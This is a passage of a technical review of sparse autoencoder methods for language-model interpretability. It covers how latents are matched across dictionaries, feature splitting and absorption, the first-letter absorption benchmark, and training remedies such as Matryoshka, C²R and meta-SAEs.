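$$s_{\text{eff}}(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\cdot\frac{Jd_j \cdot Jd_k}{\lVert Jd_j\rVert\,\lVert Jd_k\rVert} .$$

The fraction is the cosine between the two directions after the later layers have transformed them. Its absolute value is at most 1, so effect similarity cannot exceed co-activation. Two latents that never fire together therefore have an effect similarity of 0, no matter how similar their directions are.

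The transformation can also greatly change the angle between two directions. Let $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose the later layers ignore $\mathbf{u}$ but respond to $\mathbf{v}$. Two latents that point along $\mathbf{u} + 0.1\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{u} - 0.1\mathbf{v}$ have a decoder cosine of 0.98, but only their $\mathbf{v}$ components affect the output. These components have opposite signs, so the latents' effect similarity is −1 if they always fire in proportion to each other. Conversely, perpendicular directions can have identical effects if $J$ maps them to the same vector.

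A transformer's later layers are not linear, so the factorisation is only an approximation. One way to test it is to check whether a latent always changes the output in the same direction, as it would if $J$ were constant. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual latents from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded the changes in the logits. In all three types of autoencoder they tried, few latents had effects along a single direction. Latents linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects that spanned a few dimensions. The effects of latents linked to operations, such as copying a word from the prompt, were mostly scattered. Researchers can still compute effect similarity for such latents, because it compares two effects on the same input before averaging, but they have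 to measure it directly rather than multiply co-activation by a fixed cosine.

### A 70/30 split

Suppose a latent in one dictionary fires with varying strength $z$ and has an energy of 1. A second dictionary has two latents that have the same decoder direction and never fire together. One fires at strength $z$ on inputs that account for 70% of the energy, and the other fires at strength $z$ on the inputs that account for the remaining 30%.

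For the original latent and the larger part, the average product of activations is 0.7, because the two activations are equal wherever the larger part fires. Their co-activation is therefore $0.7/\sqrt{1 \times 0.7} = \sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$. The original's co-activation with the smaller part is $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$. If the output map is linear, effect similarity equals co-activation here, because all three latents have the same direction.

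| Pair | Decoder cosine | Co-activation | Effect similarity, linear output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and larger part | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Original and smaller part | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Larger part and smaller part | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a common match threshold of 0.7, all three latents are duplicates by decoder cosine. By co-activation or effect similarity, the original matches the larger part, and the smaller part has no match. Neither result identifies the split, but decoder cosine and co-activation together do. The three decoder directions are identical, the two parts never activate at the same time, and the squares of their co-activations with the original add up to 1, so the parts account for all of the original's energy.

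Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, uses a stricter criterion, asking whether removing one latent reproduces the effect of removing the other. To get the error, Li squares the distance between the two effects and divides by the square of the first effect's size. At the layer where the latents sit, the error equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,s_{\text{dec}}\,\rho,$$

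where $r$ is the second latent's root-mean-square activation divided by the first's. Li accepts a pair if the error is at most 0.25. For the original and the larger part, $r$ and $\rho$ are both $\sqrt{0.7}$, so the error is $1 + 0.7 - 1.4 = 0.3$ and the pair fails. The smaller part does worse, with an error of 0.7. Removing both parts gives an error of 0. By this criterion the original has no single counterpart in a dictionary that represents it perfectly.

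### Turning similarities into matches

A similarity measure gives a number for every pair of latents. To say which latents correspond, researchers also need a matching rule.

The simplest rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbour, the most similar latent in the other dictionary. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) does this with decoder cosines to follow features from layer to layer, and also describes a version that keeps the $k$ most similar latents. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, several latents can share one neighbour while others are not matched to at all, and the result depends on which dictionary one starts from. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out that when the rule is used to compare the neurons of whole networks, two networks can have a similarity of 0 with each other and still both score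 1 against a wider network that contains matches for the neurons of each. Average nearest-neighbour similarity thus tends to favour wide networks, and the same would apply to wide dictionaries.

Following features across layers by decoder cosine also misses many causal connections. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied triples of latents in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each triple consisted of a latent from one layer, a latent from the next layer's MLP output, and a target latent in the residual stream after that MLP. In 38,125 triples, removing the MLP latent changed the target by at least two of the target's standard deviations. In 88.0% of these, neither of the other two latents had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. In a less complete test on Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 53.6%. A low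 cosine is therefore poor evidence that two latents are unrelated, though these cases are not missed duplicates, because one latent can help cause another without representing the same feature.

A one-to-one assignment instead uses each latent once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, run the algorithm separately on encoder directions (the rows of the encoder matrix) and on decoder directions. They count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. The threshold is necessary because the algorithm gives every latent a partner, even if no similar latent is left. On their dictionaries, nearest-neighbour matching labelled essentially the same fraction of latents as shared.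 Neither method can fully represent the 70/30 split, because each gives the original latent only one partner.

Optimal transport can match one latent to several others. In Khosla and Williams's analogy, each unit in one network is a warehouse that sends goods, and each unit in the other is a warehouse that receives them. A sender's goods can be split among several receivers, and shipping costs more between less similar units. The matching is the cheapest shipping plan that empties every sender and fills every receiver.

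Khosla and Williams give every unit in a network the same quantity of goods. Suvorikova and colleagues weight latents by energy, so a latent that contributes more to the reconstruction has more to send or receive. Let $a_j$ be latent $j$'s share of the total energy in its dictionary, and $b_k$ the share of latent $k$ in the other. The plan is a table of non-negative numbers $P_{jk}$ whose rows add up to the $a_j$ and whose columns add up to the $b_k$. It minimises

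$$\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\,c_{jk} \;+\; \varepsilon \sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\log\frac{P_{jk}}{a_j b_k}, \qquad c_{jk} = 2\,(1 - \rho(j,k)).$$

The first sum is the transport cost. Per unit of energy moved, it is 0 when the two latents have a co-activation of 1, and it is 2 when they never fire together. The second sum smooths the plan by spreading energy over more pairs, and the constant $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly. The fraction of latent $j$ matched to latent $k$ is $P_{jk}/a_j$. The transport cost also measures how much the whole dictionaries differ, and it is exactly the sum of contributions from individual latents.

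*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) applies optimal transport to each pair of latents separately. It represents each latent by an activation-weighted distribution and measures how much two latents differ by how much mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

### Splits and absorption in a transport plan

In the plan for the 70/30 split, 70% of the original latent's energy goes to the larger part and 30% to the smaller, and neither part receives energy from any other latent. With only these three latents, the row and column totals allow no other plan. In full dictionaries, the plan can also match these latents with others, so the split may be less clear.

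Even for this perfect split, the transport cost computed from unrounded co-activations is $0.7 \times 0.327 + 0.3 \times 0.905 \approx 0.50$, a quarter of the maximum, although the two dictionaries reconstruct every input identically. A high transport cost between dictionaries therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they represent different information. If the cost used decoder cosines instead, it would be zero for this split.

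Absorption produces a different pattern. In the earlier example, the parent feature occurs on 25% of inputs and the child feature accompanies it on 5%. In the faithful dictionary, the parent latent has an energy of 0.25 and the child latent 0.05. In the absorbing dictionary, the parent latent has 0.20 and the absorbing latent, which fires at $\sqrt{2}$, has 0.10. The optimal plan without smoothing is shown below, in energy before dividing by the total.

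| From the faithful dictionary | To the parent latent | To the absorbing latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Child latent | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A fifth of the parent latent's energy goes to the absorbing latent, which is exactly the share that the dictionary has absorbed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that these two shares are equal whenever parent and child keep a fixed ratio of strengths and only these four latents are involved. The decoder cosine of the two parent latents is 1, so it does not reveal the absorption.

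In a split, one latent sends energy to several others that have no other source. In absorption, the receiving latent also gets energy from a second latent. A latent that combines two independent features, such as "blue" and "square", can also have two sources, so this pattern doesn't prove absorption. The interpretation also depends on the cost. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case in which the parent and child push the output in opposite directions. If the cost uses effect similarity, the lowest-cost plan in this case sends the child's energy to the parent latent instead of the absorbing one.

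### What the comparison found in trained dictionaries

Suvorikova and colleagues ran their most detailed tests on TinyStories-1M, a language model with about a million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They trained five dictionaries of 64 latents each, changing only the random seed, and compared them on stories about animals and stories about family.

The measures gave very different results on these dictionaries. With nearest-neighbour matching and a threshold of 0.7, about 1% of latents had a match by decoder cosine, compared with 31% by co-activation on the animal stories and 29% on the family stories. Part of this gap may be due to chance. Each dictionary activates 16 of its 64 latents on every token, so a typical latent fires on about a quarter of tokens, often enough to raise its co-activation with unrelated latents.

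Latent 21 in one dictionary and latent 13 in another are a partial match. Both respond most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, 98.75% of latent 21's energy goes to latent 13, but this makes up only 54.76% of latent 13's energy. A one-to-one rule could pair the two latents but would not show that nearly half of latent 13's energy is not matched by latent 21. Latent 13 also seems broader, as 54% of its energy falls on family words, compared with 81% for latent 21. Smoothing is unlikely to explain the mismatch, because when the researchers compared each dictionary with itself at the same setting, 99.8% of the energy stayed with the same latent on average.

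The choice of text also affects the result. The mean transport cost was 1.028 on animal stories and 1.054 on family stories, a difference of 2.6% with a 95% confidence interval well above zero. In an extension to 20 dictionaries, all 190 pairs differed in the same direction. Changes in each latent's energy accounted for about 64% of the difference, and changes in co-activation accounted for the rest. The decoder directions were the same for both topics, so comparing decoder cosines alone could not have detected the difference.

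In larger models the topic effect was not consistent. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M with dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents. The differences ranged from −2.3% to +2.1%, and with ten seeds at the smaller width, the confidence intervals included zero for all three models. However, a small overall difference can hide changes that nearly cancel. In GPT-2 Small at the smaller width, changes in co-activation raised the cost on family stories by 0.0027, while changes in energy lowered it by 0.0029. Many individual matches also changed between topics. In each setting, 55 to 73 of the 120 matched fractions tested differed significantly after correction for multiple tests.

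Much of the difference between dictionaries was in low-energy latents. For each dictionary, the researchers ranked the latents by energy on neutral stories and divided them into groups holding about 50%, 40% and 10% of the total energy. In the larger models, the top group accounted for only 16–29% of the transport cost, while the bottom group accounted for 28–40%. The top group contained at most 16 latents, which often fired on punctuation and function words. Two dictionaries can therefore have similar latents where those latents contribute most to the reconstruction, and still differ in many of the rarer ones, which may be the ones a researcher cares about.

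Smoothing makes the size of this effect less certain. When a dictionary was compared with itself, 73–81% of the energy stayed with the same latent in GPT-2 Small and TinyStories-33M, but only 28–29% did in Pythia-160M, so some of the measured disagreement comes from the method. This error may affect low-energy latents more, since the smoothing term favours high-energy partners.

Rare texts cause a separate problem, because the confidence intervals reflect only the variation in the sample. In one simulation, a type of document with a large influence on the result made up 0.5% of the population. Of 200 samples of 64 documents each, 145 contained no document of that type, and in all 145 the intervals missed at least one of the true values.

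### From a match to the same effect or meaning

If two latents have the same direction and the same activation on every input, they make identical contributions, so removing either has the same effect. Real matches are rarely that close. Li tested how much the differences matter in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using dictionaries trained from different seeds. For each of three combinations of model, layer and dictionary width, Li took 2,560 pairs that a one-to-one assignment had matched by decoder cosine. Li removed each latent of a pair separately and compared the changes in the model's final output. The two changes agreed within the same error limit of 0.25 for 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs in the three combinations.

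As a check, Li made copies of the dictionaries that kept every decoder direction but exchanged the encoder rows among latents. Each latent then had a decoder cosine of 1 with its counterpart but fired on different inputs. None of these 640 pairs passed. Also requiring similar encoder directions helps, but in the setting with the fewest passes, 208 of 512 pairs still failed with both cosines above 0.7.

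Splitting explains few of these failures. Li also tried replacing each match with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other dictionary. In the most successful setting, this raised the number of passes from 1,790 to only 1,852. So most latents that lacked a single good match had no good combination either, at least in these image models.

The error formula from the 70/30 example predicted the outcome well without running the later layers. It was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on encoder and decoder cosines. One of its mistakes persisted on a new set of images. That pair had an error of 0.178 at the layer but 0.451 at the output, so the later layers had amplified a small difference.

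Similar effects don't establish that two latents have the same meaning. Researchers usually label a latent from the inputs on which it fires. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the latents that best capture input patterns rarely have a clear, understandable effect on the output. A label that fits a latent's inputs may therefore be a poor description of its effect on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues leave verbal explanations out of their comparison. Li planned to check whether latents that pass the output test keep the same name in the other dictionary, but could name too few latents from the images' available object labels to get an answer.

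## Testing latents against labelled concepts

Similarity measures compare latents only with other latents, so they can miss errors that two latents share. For example, if two dictionaries each have a "starts with S" latent that does not activate on "short", the two latents can still match perfectly. When a concept has known labels, researchers know which inputs should activate its latent, so they can count the inputs it misses and look for other latents that activate on them.

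### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token as their concept. The labels follow from the spelling, so they are exact and easy to obtain, and the alphabet provides 26 such concepts. After a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", Gemma 2 2B usually completes the line correctly for a new word. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the new word's token and passed it through dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection.

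They first trained a logistic regression probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. If a probe succeeds on a test token, a single direction in the activation is enough to identify the letter. If a dictionary's latents miss that token, they have failed to pick out information that was in the activation.

Next they looked for the latent that best matched each probe, judging by the cosine similarity between the probe and the latent's encoder direction. For most letters, one or two latents stood out clearly. They scored these latents by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of the letter's tokens on which it fires):

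$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On average, the latents scored below the probes in every dictionary. When L0, the average number of active latents per token, was low, the latents rarely fired on a wrong letter but missed many tokens. At high L0, they missed fewer tokens but fired on many wrong ones.

A latent may also score badly because the dictionary has split its letter among several latents. To check for this, Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probing. They trained a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty on its weights, kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trained an ordinary probe on only those. They raised $k$ one step at a time and counted a split whenever F1 rose by more than 0.03.

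In a dictionary for layer 0, adding a second latent raised F1 for the letter L by about 0.08, and each later latent added less than 0.01. The first two were the lower-case and capital latents from the earlier example. For N, every latent after the first added less than 0.01. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would have separated cases like L from cases like N. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

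The threshold also sets a minimum size for a split. If a latent never fires on a wrong letter and covers 80% of its own letter's tokens, its F1 is 0.89, and a second latent has to cover about another 5% of the tokens to raise F1 by 0.03. A second latent that adds only one word in five hundred raises F1 by about 0.001. An exact duplicate adds nothing, because it fires on tokens that the first latent already covers. K-sparse probing can therefore find the large pieces of a concept, but not duplicates or gaps the size of a single word.

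### The gap at "short"

The "starts with S" latent described earlier, which has an F1 of 0.81, is latent 6510 in a layer 3 dictionary with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59. On "short", latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word. The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the first-letter information is present even though latent 6510 does not fire.

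The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. A search for similar latents with a threshold of 0.7 would not connect it to the letter. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so on "short" it adds about as much of the S direction to the residual stream as latent 6510 adds on other words.

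To test whether the model uses that component, the researchers switched off latents one at a time on the "short" token and measured the change in

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l,$$

where $g_l$ is the logit for letter $l$ and $y$ is the correct letter. They added the dictionary's reconstruction error back to its output, so that inserting the dictionary did not itself change the model's answer. Switching off latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

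Latent 1085 probably also represents what "short" means, so this drop alone does not identify the cause. The researchers repeated the ablation after projecting the probe direction $p$ out of the latent's decoder direction $d$, which leaves $d - (d \cdot p)\,p$. Removing only this remainder had no significant effect, so the model's answer depended on the small S component.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and activating the latent for another. With the best dictionaries for layers 7 to 9, this often worked on average, but the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this unevenness, since switching off the main latent has no effect on a token where it was already inactive.

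### The absorption rate

To measure absorption across many dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" case into a rule:

1. Find the letter's main latents with k-sparse probing, so that an ordinary split does not count as a gap.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
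3. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of switching off each latent. This step uses integrated gradients, a faster approximation to ablation.
4. Find the latent whose removal lowers $m$ the most. Count an absorption if its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025 and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they expect any minimum lead between 0.5 and 3.0 to work equally well. Most absorbing latents had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe.

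Every dictionary they tested showed absorption, including smaller sets they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate rose with width and with sparsity. It had no obvious pattern across layers but varied widely between letters. The theory predicts the effect of width, because a wider dictionary has room for more word-specific latents, each of which can fire in place of a letter's latent on some words.

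These rates are probably too low. The count can miss an absorption shared by two latents, since neither may lead by 1.0, and it excludes any token on which the main latent still fires weakly.

The rule also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. The model gives its answer at the end of the prompt, so attention heads must copy the letter there from the word's token. An activation patching experiment showed that this happens around layer 18. From that layer on, removing a latent at the word's token hardly affects the answer, even if the latent still carries the letter. The measured absorption rate would therefore fall to zero, however common absorption was.

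### Scoring partial and shared absorption

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at any layer. Let $a_i$ be the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $p$ the probe direction, both of length one. The latent then contributes $a_i\,d_i \cdot p$ to the letter's direction. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents, $A$ the total from other latents with positive contributions, and $T$ the projection of the model's own activation onto $p$. If the probe is right about a token and $M$ is less than $T$, the token's score is

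$$\frac{A}{A+M}.$$

All other tokens score zero, and the dictionary's absorption score is the mean over the tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

In the toy example of partial absorption, when the parent and child features were both at full strength, the parent latent still fired at 0.22 and the child latent supplied the remaining 0.78 of the parent direction. The original rule counts no absorption here because the main latent is active. The new score is $0.78/(0.78+0.22) = 0.78$, and it would be the same if several latents shared the 0.78.

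However, the new score is less selective. It has optional limits on the absorbing latents' similarity to the probe, their number, and their share of $T$, but the default values exclude nothing, so any active latent with a positive projection onto the probe direction counts as absorbing, even if the overlap is accidental. Unlike the ablation, the score also doesn't show that the model uses the component.

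Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven types, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000. On Gemma 2 2B, absorption grew with width in every type, though only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries, and it fell as L0 rose. But raising L0 is not a good remedy, because the main latent for a letter then misses fewer of that letter's tokens only because it no longer distinguishes the letter from others. At an L0 of 640, Zhang and colleagues found that the main latent for a letter fired on at least half of the tokens of 8.9 letters on average.

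### Matryoshka dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, use the reconstruction loss to counter absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the method as training nested dictionaries of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ at the same time. Each has to reconstruct the input from the first $m_i$ latents alone. With latent activations $f_j$ and a learned offset $b$, the reconstruction, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives in matrix form, is

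$$\hat{x}^{(m_i)} = \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} f_j\,d_j + b.$$

Training minimises the reconstruction errors of all the nested dictionaries together. The dictionary sizes are either fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch.

The earlier example of a parent $\mathbf{u}$ and a child $\mathbf{v}$ shows why this helps. Suppose the smallest dictionary includes the parent latent but not the child latent. On the input $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$, a faithful parent latent reconstructs $\mathbf{u}$ and leaves a squared error of 1, while an absorbing parent latent does not activate and leaves a squared error of 2. The features occur together on 5% of inputs, so absorption raises this dictionary's average squared error by 0.05. It lowers the L1 penalty by only about $0.03\lambda$, so the faithful version has the lower loss unless $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

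The protection works only if the parent latent belongs to a smaller nested dictionary than the child latent. If both first appear in the same dictionary, training still favours absorption. The smallest dictionaries also remain prone to hedging.

In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka dictionaries had the best absorption scores on Gemma 2 2B, and at an L0 of 40 to 200 they led on five of the eight metrics. They reconstructed activations less well than TopK and Batch TopK dictionaries, and above an L0 of 200 their advantage often disappeared. Results on the much smaller Pythia-160M differed substantially. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to that model's weaker representation of concepts such as spelling, which would make the test less suitable for small models.

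### Cross-sample consistency

Jin and colleagues keep the dictionary undivided. Their method, C²R, applies the batch-level penalty described earlier to each latent and the latent with the most similar decoder direction. To limit the extra computation, they search for neighbours within random blocks of 8,192 latents and apply the penalty only every fifth training step.

They compared it with three alternatives on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. One alternative was OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalises similar decoder directions regardless of the latents' activations. The table gives averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption. The third column gives the total number of extra main latents across all 26 letters. The fourth gives the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour. The last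 measures how well the model's output is preserved when the reconstruction replaces the activation, where 1 is perfect.

| Dictionary | Absorption score | Extra main latents | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Output fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.75 | 0.19 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.963 |

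C²R cut absorption by about two thirds without reducing fidelity. The Matryoshka dictionaries cut it further but slightly reduced fidelity. The intervals for C²R and OrtSAE overlap, so it's unclear which absorbs less. The splitting results are much weaker evidence, because the methods differ by one or two latents across the whole alphabet and the interval for Batch TopK alone extends almost two latents in either direction.

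A bad dictionary can also get a good absorption score. When Jin and colleagues applied the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026, below the Matryoshka figure. But output fidelity fell to 0.944, and the nearest-neighbour cosine rose to 0.57, so the latents had become far more alike. Strengthening the standard penalty also reduced absorption further, to 0.043, but again lowered fidelity. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also suppress distinct features whose directions are similar.

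### A penalty on decomposable latents

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, aims at latents that blend several features. A second, much smaller autoencoder learns to rebuild the main dictionary's decoder directions from a few shared components. If it reconstructs direction $d_i$ as $\hat{d}_i$, the main dictionary pays a penalty proportional to the average of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

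where $\sigma$ sets how close the reconstruction must be to incur a large penalty. Training alternates between the two autoencoders, so the main dictionary keeps moving away from directions that the small one can rebuild.

On GPT-2 Large, Levinson compared a dictionary trained this way with an ordinary one of the same size. The average strength of the correlation between two latents' firing was 7.5% lower in the new dictionary. In an interpretability test, a language model used a description of each latent to tell real activating examples from altered ones. The mean score was 0.248, compared with 0.230 for the ordinary dictionary, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 51.6% of matched latents improved. The new dictionary's squared reconstruction error was 9.3% higher. Inserting it into the model raised prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary dictionary.

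The method can replace one latent with several. The ordinary dictionary had one latent for the word "too", and the new dictionary had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". Their interpretability scores were 0.68 and 0.17, both below the original latent's 0.73. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 9B, the method replaced a latent for "cookies" with one for food and two for web tracking. This would count as splitting if the label were "the word *cookies*", but if the two meanings had separate labels, the original latent would count as a blend. Even with separate labels, one of the two web-tracking latents may be unnecessary.

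Levinson did not run the first-letter test. The penalty might reduce absorption, because an absorbing latent's decoder direction contains its parent's direction. The co-firing result doesn't show whether it does, because full absorption also stops parent and child latents from firing together, so less co-firing is not necessarily an improvement.

### Distilling a core of useful latents

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* starts from a trained Matryoshka dictionary and keeps the latents that matter most to the model's predictions. It scores each latent in the smallest nested dictionary by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the next-token loss along its decoder direction. The smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score becomes the core. It then trains a new dictionary that keeps the core's encoder directions frozen and learns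 everything else from scratch.

After seven such cycles on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had been in the core for the last two. New dictionaries built around these latents had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries. To check that the selection mattered, the researchers also trained a dictionary around a random core of the same size, and it almost stopped using that core during training.

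Part of the benefit could come from how the method handles sparsity. In the main version, core latents do not compete for the limited number of active places, which weakens the incentive to silence a general latent but also leaves more latents active. Because a higher L0 lowers absorption by itself, the researchers trained another version with the usual limit on all latents, and it showed similar overall trends. Freezing the encoder directions may also help by preventing core latents from acquiring new exceptions in those directions, though any existing exceptions would stay.

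Finding the core takes seven full training runs, although later dictionaries can reuse it with the normal amount of compute. Interpretability scores also dropped sharply in the dictionaries with the fewest active latents.

### From spelling to other concepts

Even on the spelling test, results for one model do not predict those for another. At layer 20, Jin and colleagues' ordinary Batch TopK dictionary had an absorption score of 0.147 on Llama-3-8B and 0.007 on Qwen3-8B. Matryoshka had the lowest score on Llama, at 0.035 compared with 0.041 for C²R. On Qwen, where there was little absorption to remove, C²R had the lowest score, at 0.002 compared with 0.003 for Matryoshka.

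Small differences between dictionaries may also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the quality metrics in *SAEBench*, partly by rerunning them with new random seeds on the same dictionary. The metrics varied more between reruns, and separated dictionaries less well, than researchers had assumed. A variant of k-sparse probing was the most reliable, but even it distinguished poorly between versions of the same architecture. Chanin advises against using two other metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, both of which Jin and colleagues had cited as evidence that C²R's benefits extend to practical tasks.

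Spelling is also an unusual concept because many words start with each letter, many of those words have their own latents, and the labels are never ambiguous. *SAEBench* applies k-sparse probing to 35 other classification tasks, including professions, languages and news topics. These tasks can be used to test whether one latent is enough to detect a concept, but the absorption score covers only first letters.

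In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for absorption in dictionaries trained on visual data. They tested pairs of latents in which one appears to be a more specific version of the other, such as "tennis racket" and "tennis". One measure is the probability that the parent latent is active when the child latent is. In the example with $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, this is 1 for the faithful dictionary and 0 for the absorbing one. A parent latent that still fires weakly would pass this test, so they also measured whether its activation rises with that of its most active child. Both complete and gradual absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies, even though the methods studied impose a hierarchical structure.

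Absorption is therefore not limited to spelling, but the remedy with the best spelling score may not be the best for images or deceptive text. The visual test can also miss absorption, because it uses no labels and takes its hierarchy from the dictionary. If that hierarchy is based on which latents fire together, it can omit a fully absorbed pair, because those two latents never fire together.

The safest way to check a particular concept is to label examples of it and repeat the test. The *SAEBench* version makes this practical because it needs only labels and a probe, but it depends on the probe having found the right direction. First letters are easy to verify, but a probe for deception might partly detect a correlated property, such as an evasive tone. Latents for that property would then count as absorbing deception.

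## Comparing dictionaries trained with different sizes, data and random seeds

For a few concepts, such as first letters, researchers can use labels to determine what a latent should do. For everything else a network may represent, they have no list of features to count duplicates against, but they can test whether such a list exists. If it does, dictionaries trained separately on the same model should share many latents, even if their widths, training data or random seeds differ. Leask and colleagues call the indivisible features on such a list canonical units.

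### Stitching latents into a smaller dictionary

A wider dictionary usually reconstructs activations better. It may have latents for features that the narrower one missed, or it may divide the same features more finely. SAE stitching separates the two cases. Researchers copy a latent from the larger dictionary into the smaller one and measure the change in squared reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added missing information. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction includes it twice. For example, if both dictionaries have a perfect latent for a feature of strength 1, the stitched dictionary reconstructs it at strength 2, and the error goes from 0 to 1.

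In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tried this with dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small. They also recorded each new latent's highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller dictionary.

| Highest cosine with the smaller dictionary | Latents that lower the error | Latents that raise the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
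| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

Cosine similarity alone correctly classifies 80% of the latents. The threshold is a rule of thumb. Bussmann and Leask call it somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries. The 281 exceptions show that a latent can resemble an existing one and still add something, such as by firing where the other does not.

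One of the novel latents fires on "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with it and fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". On inputs where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's error is only 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, which shows that it was incomplete.

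Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts instead of being added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. Some groups were ordinary splits, with one latent from the smaller dictionary linked to several from the larger. In others, one latent from the larger dictionary was linked to several from the smaller, as a "blue square" latent would be linked to separate latents for "blue" and "square".

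### Taking "Einstein" apart

To see whether wide dictionaries contain many such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE. Like the second autoencoder in Levinson's method, it learns to rebuild another dictionary's decoder directions. Their main dictionary had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE rebuilt each latent's direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. For example, it rebuilt the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein from meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

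The researchers then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from the ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse.

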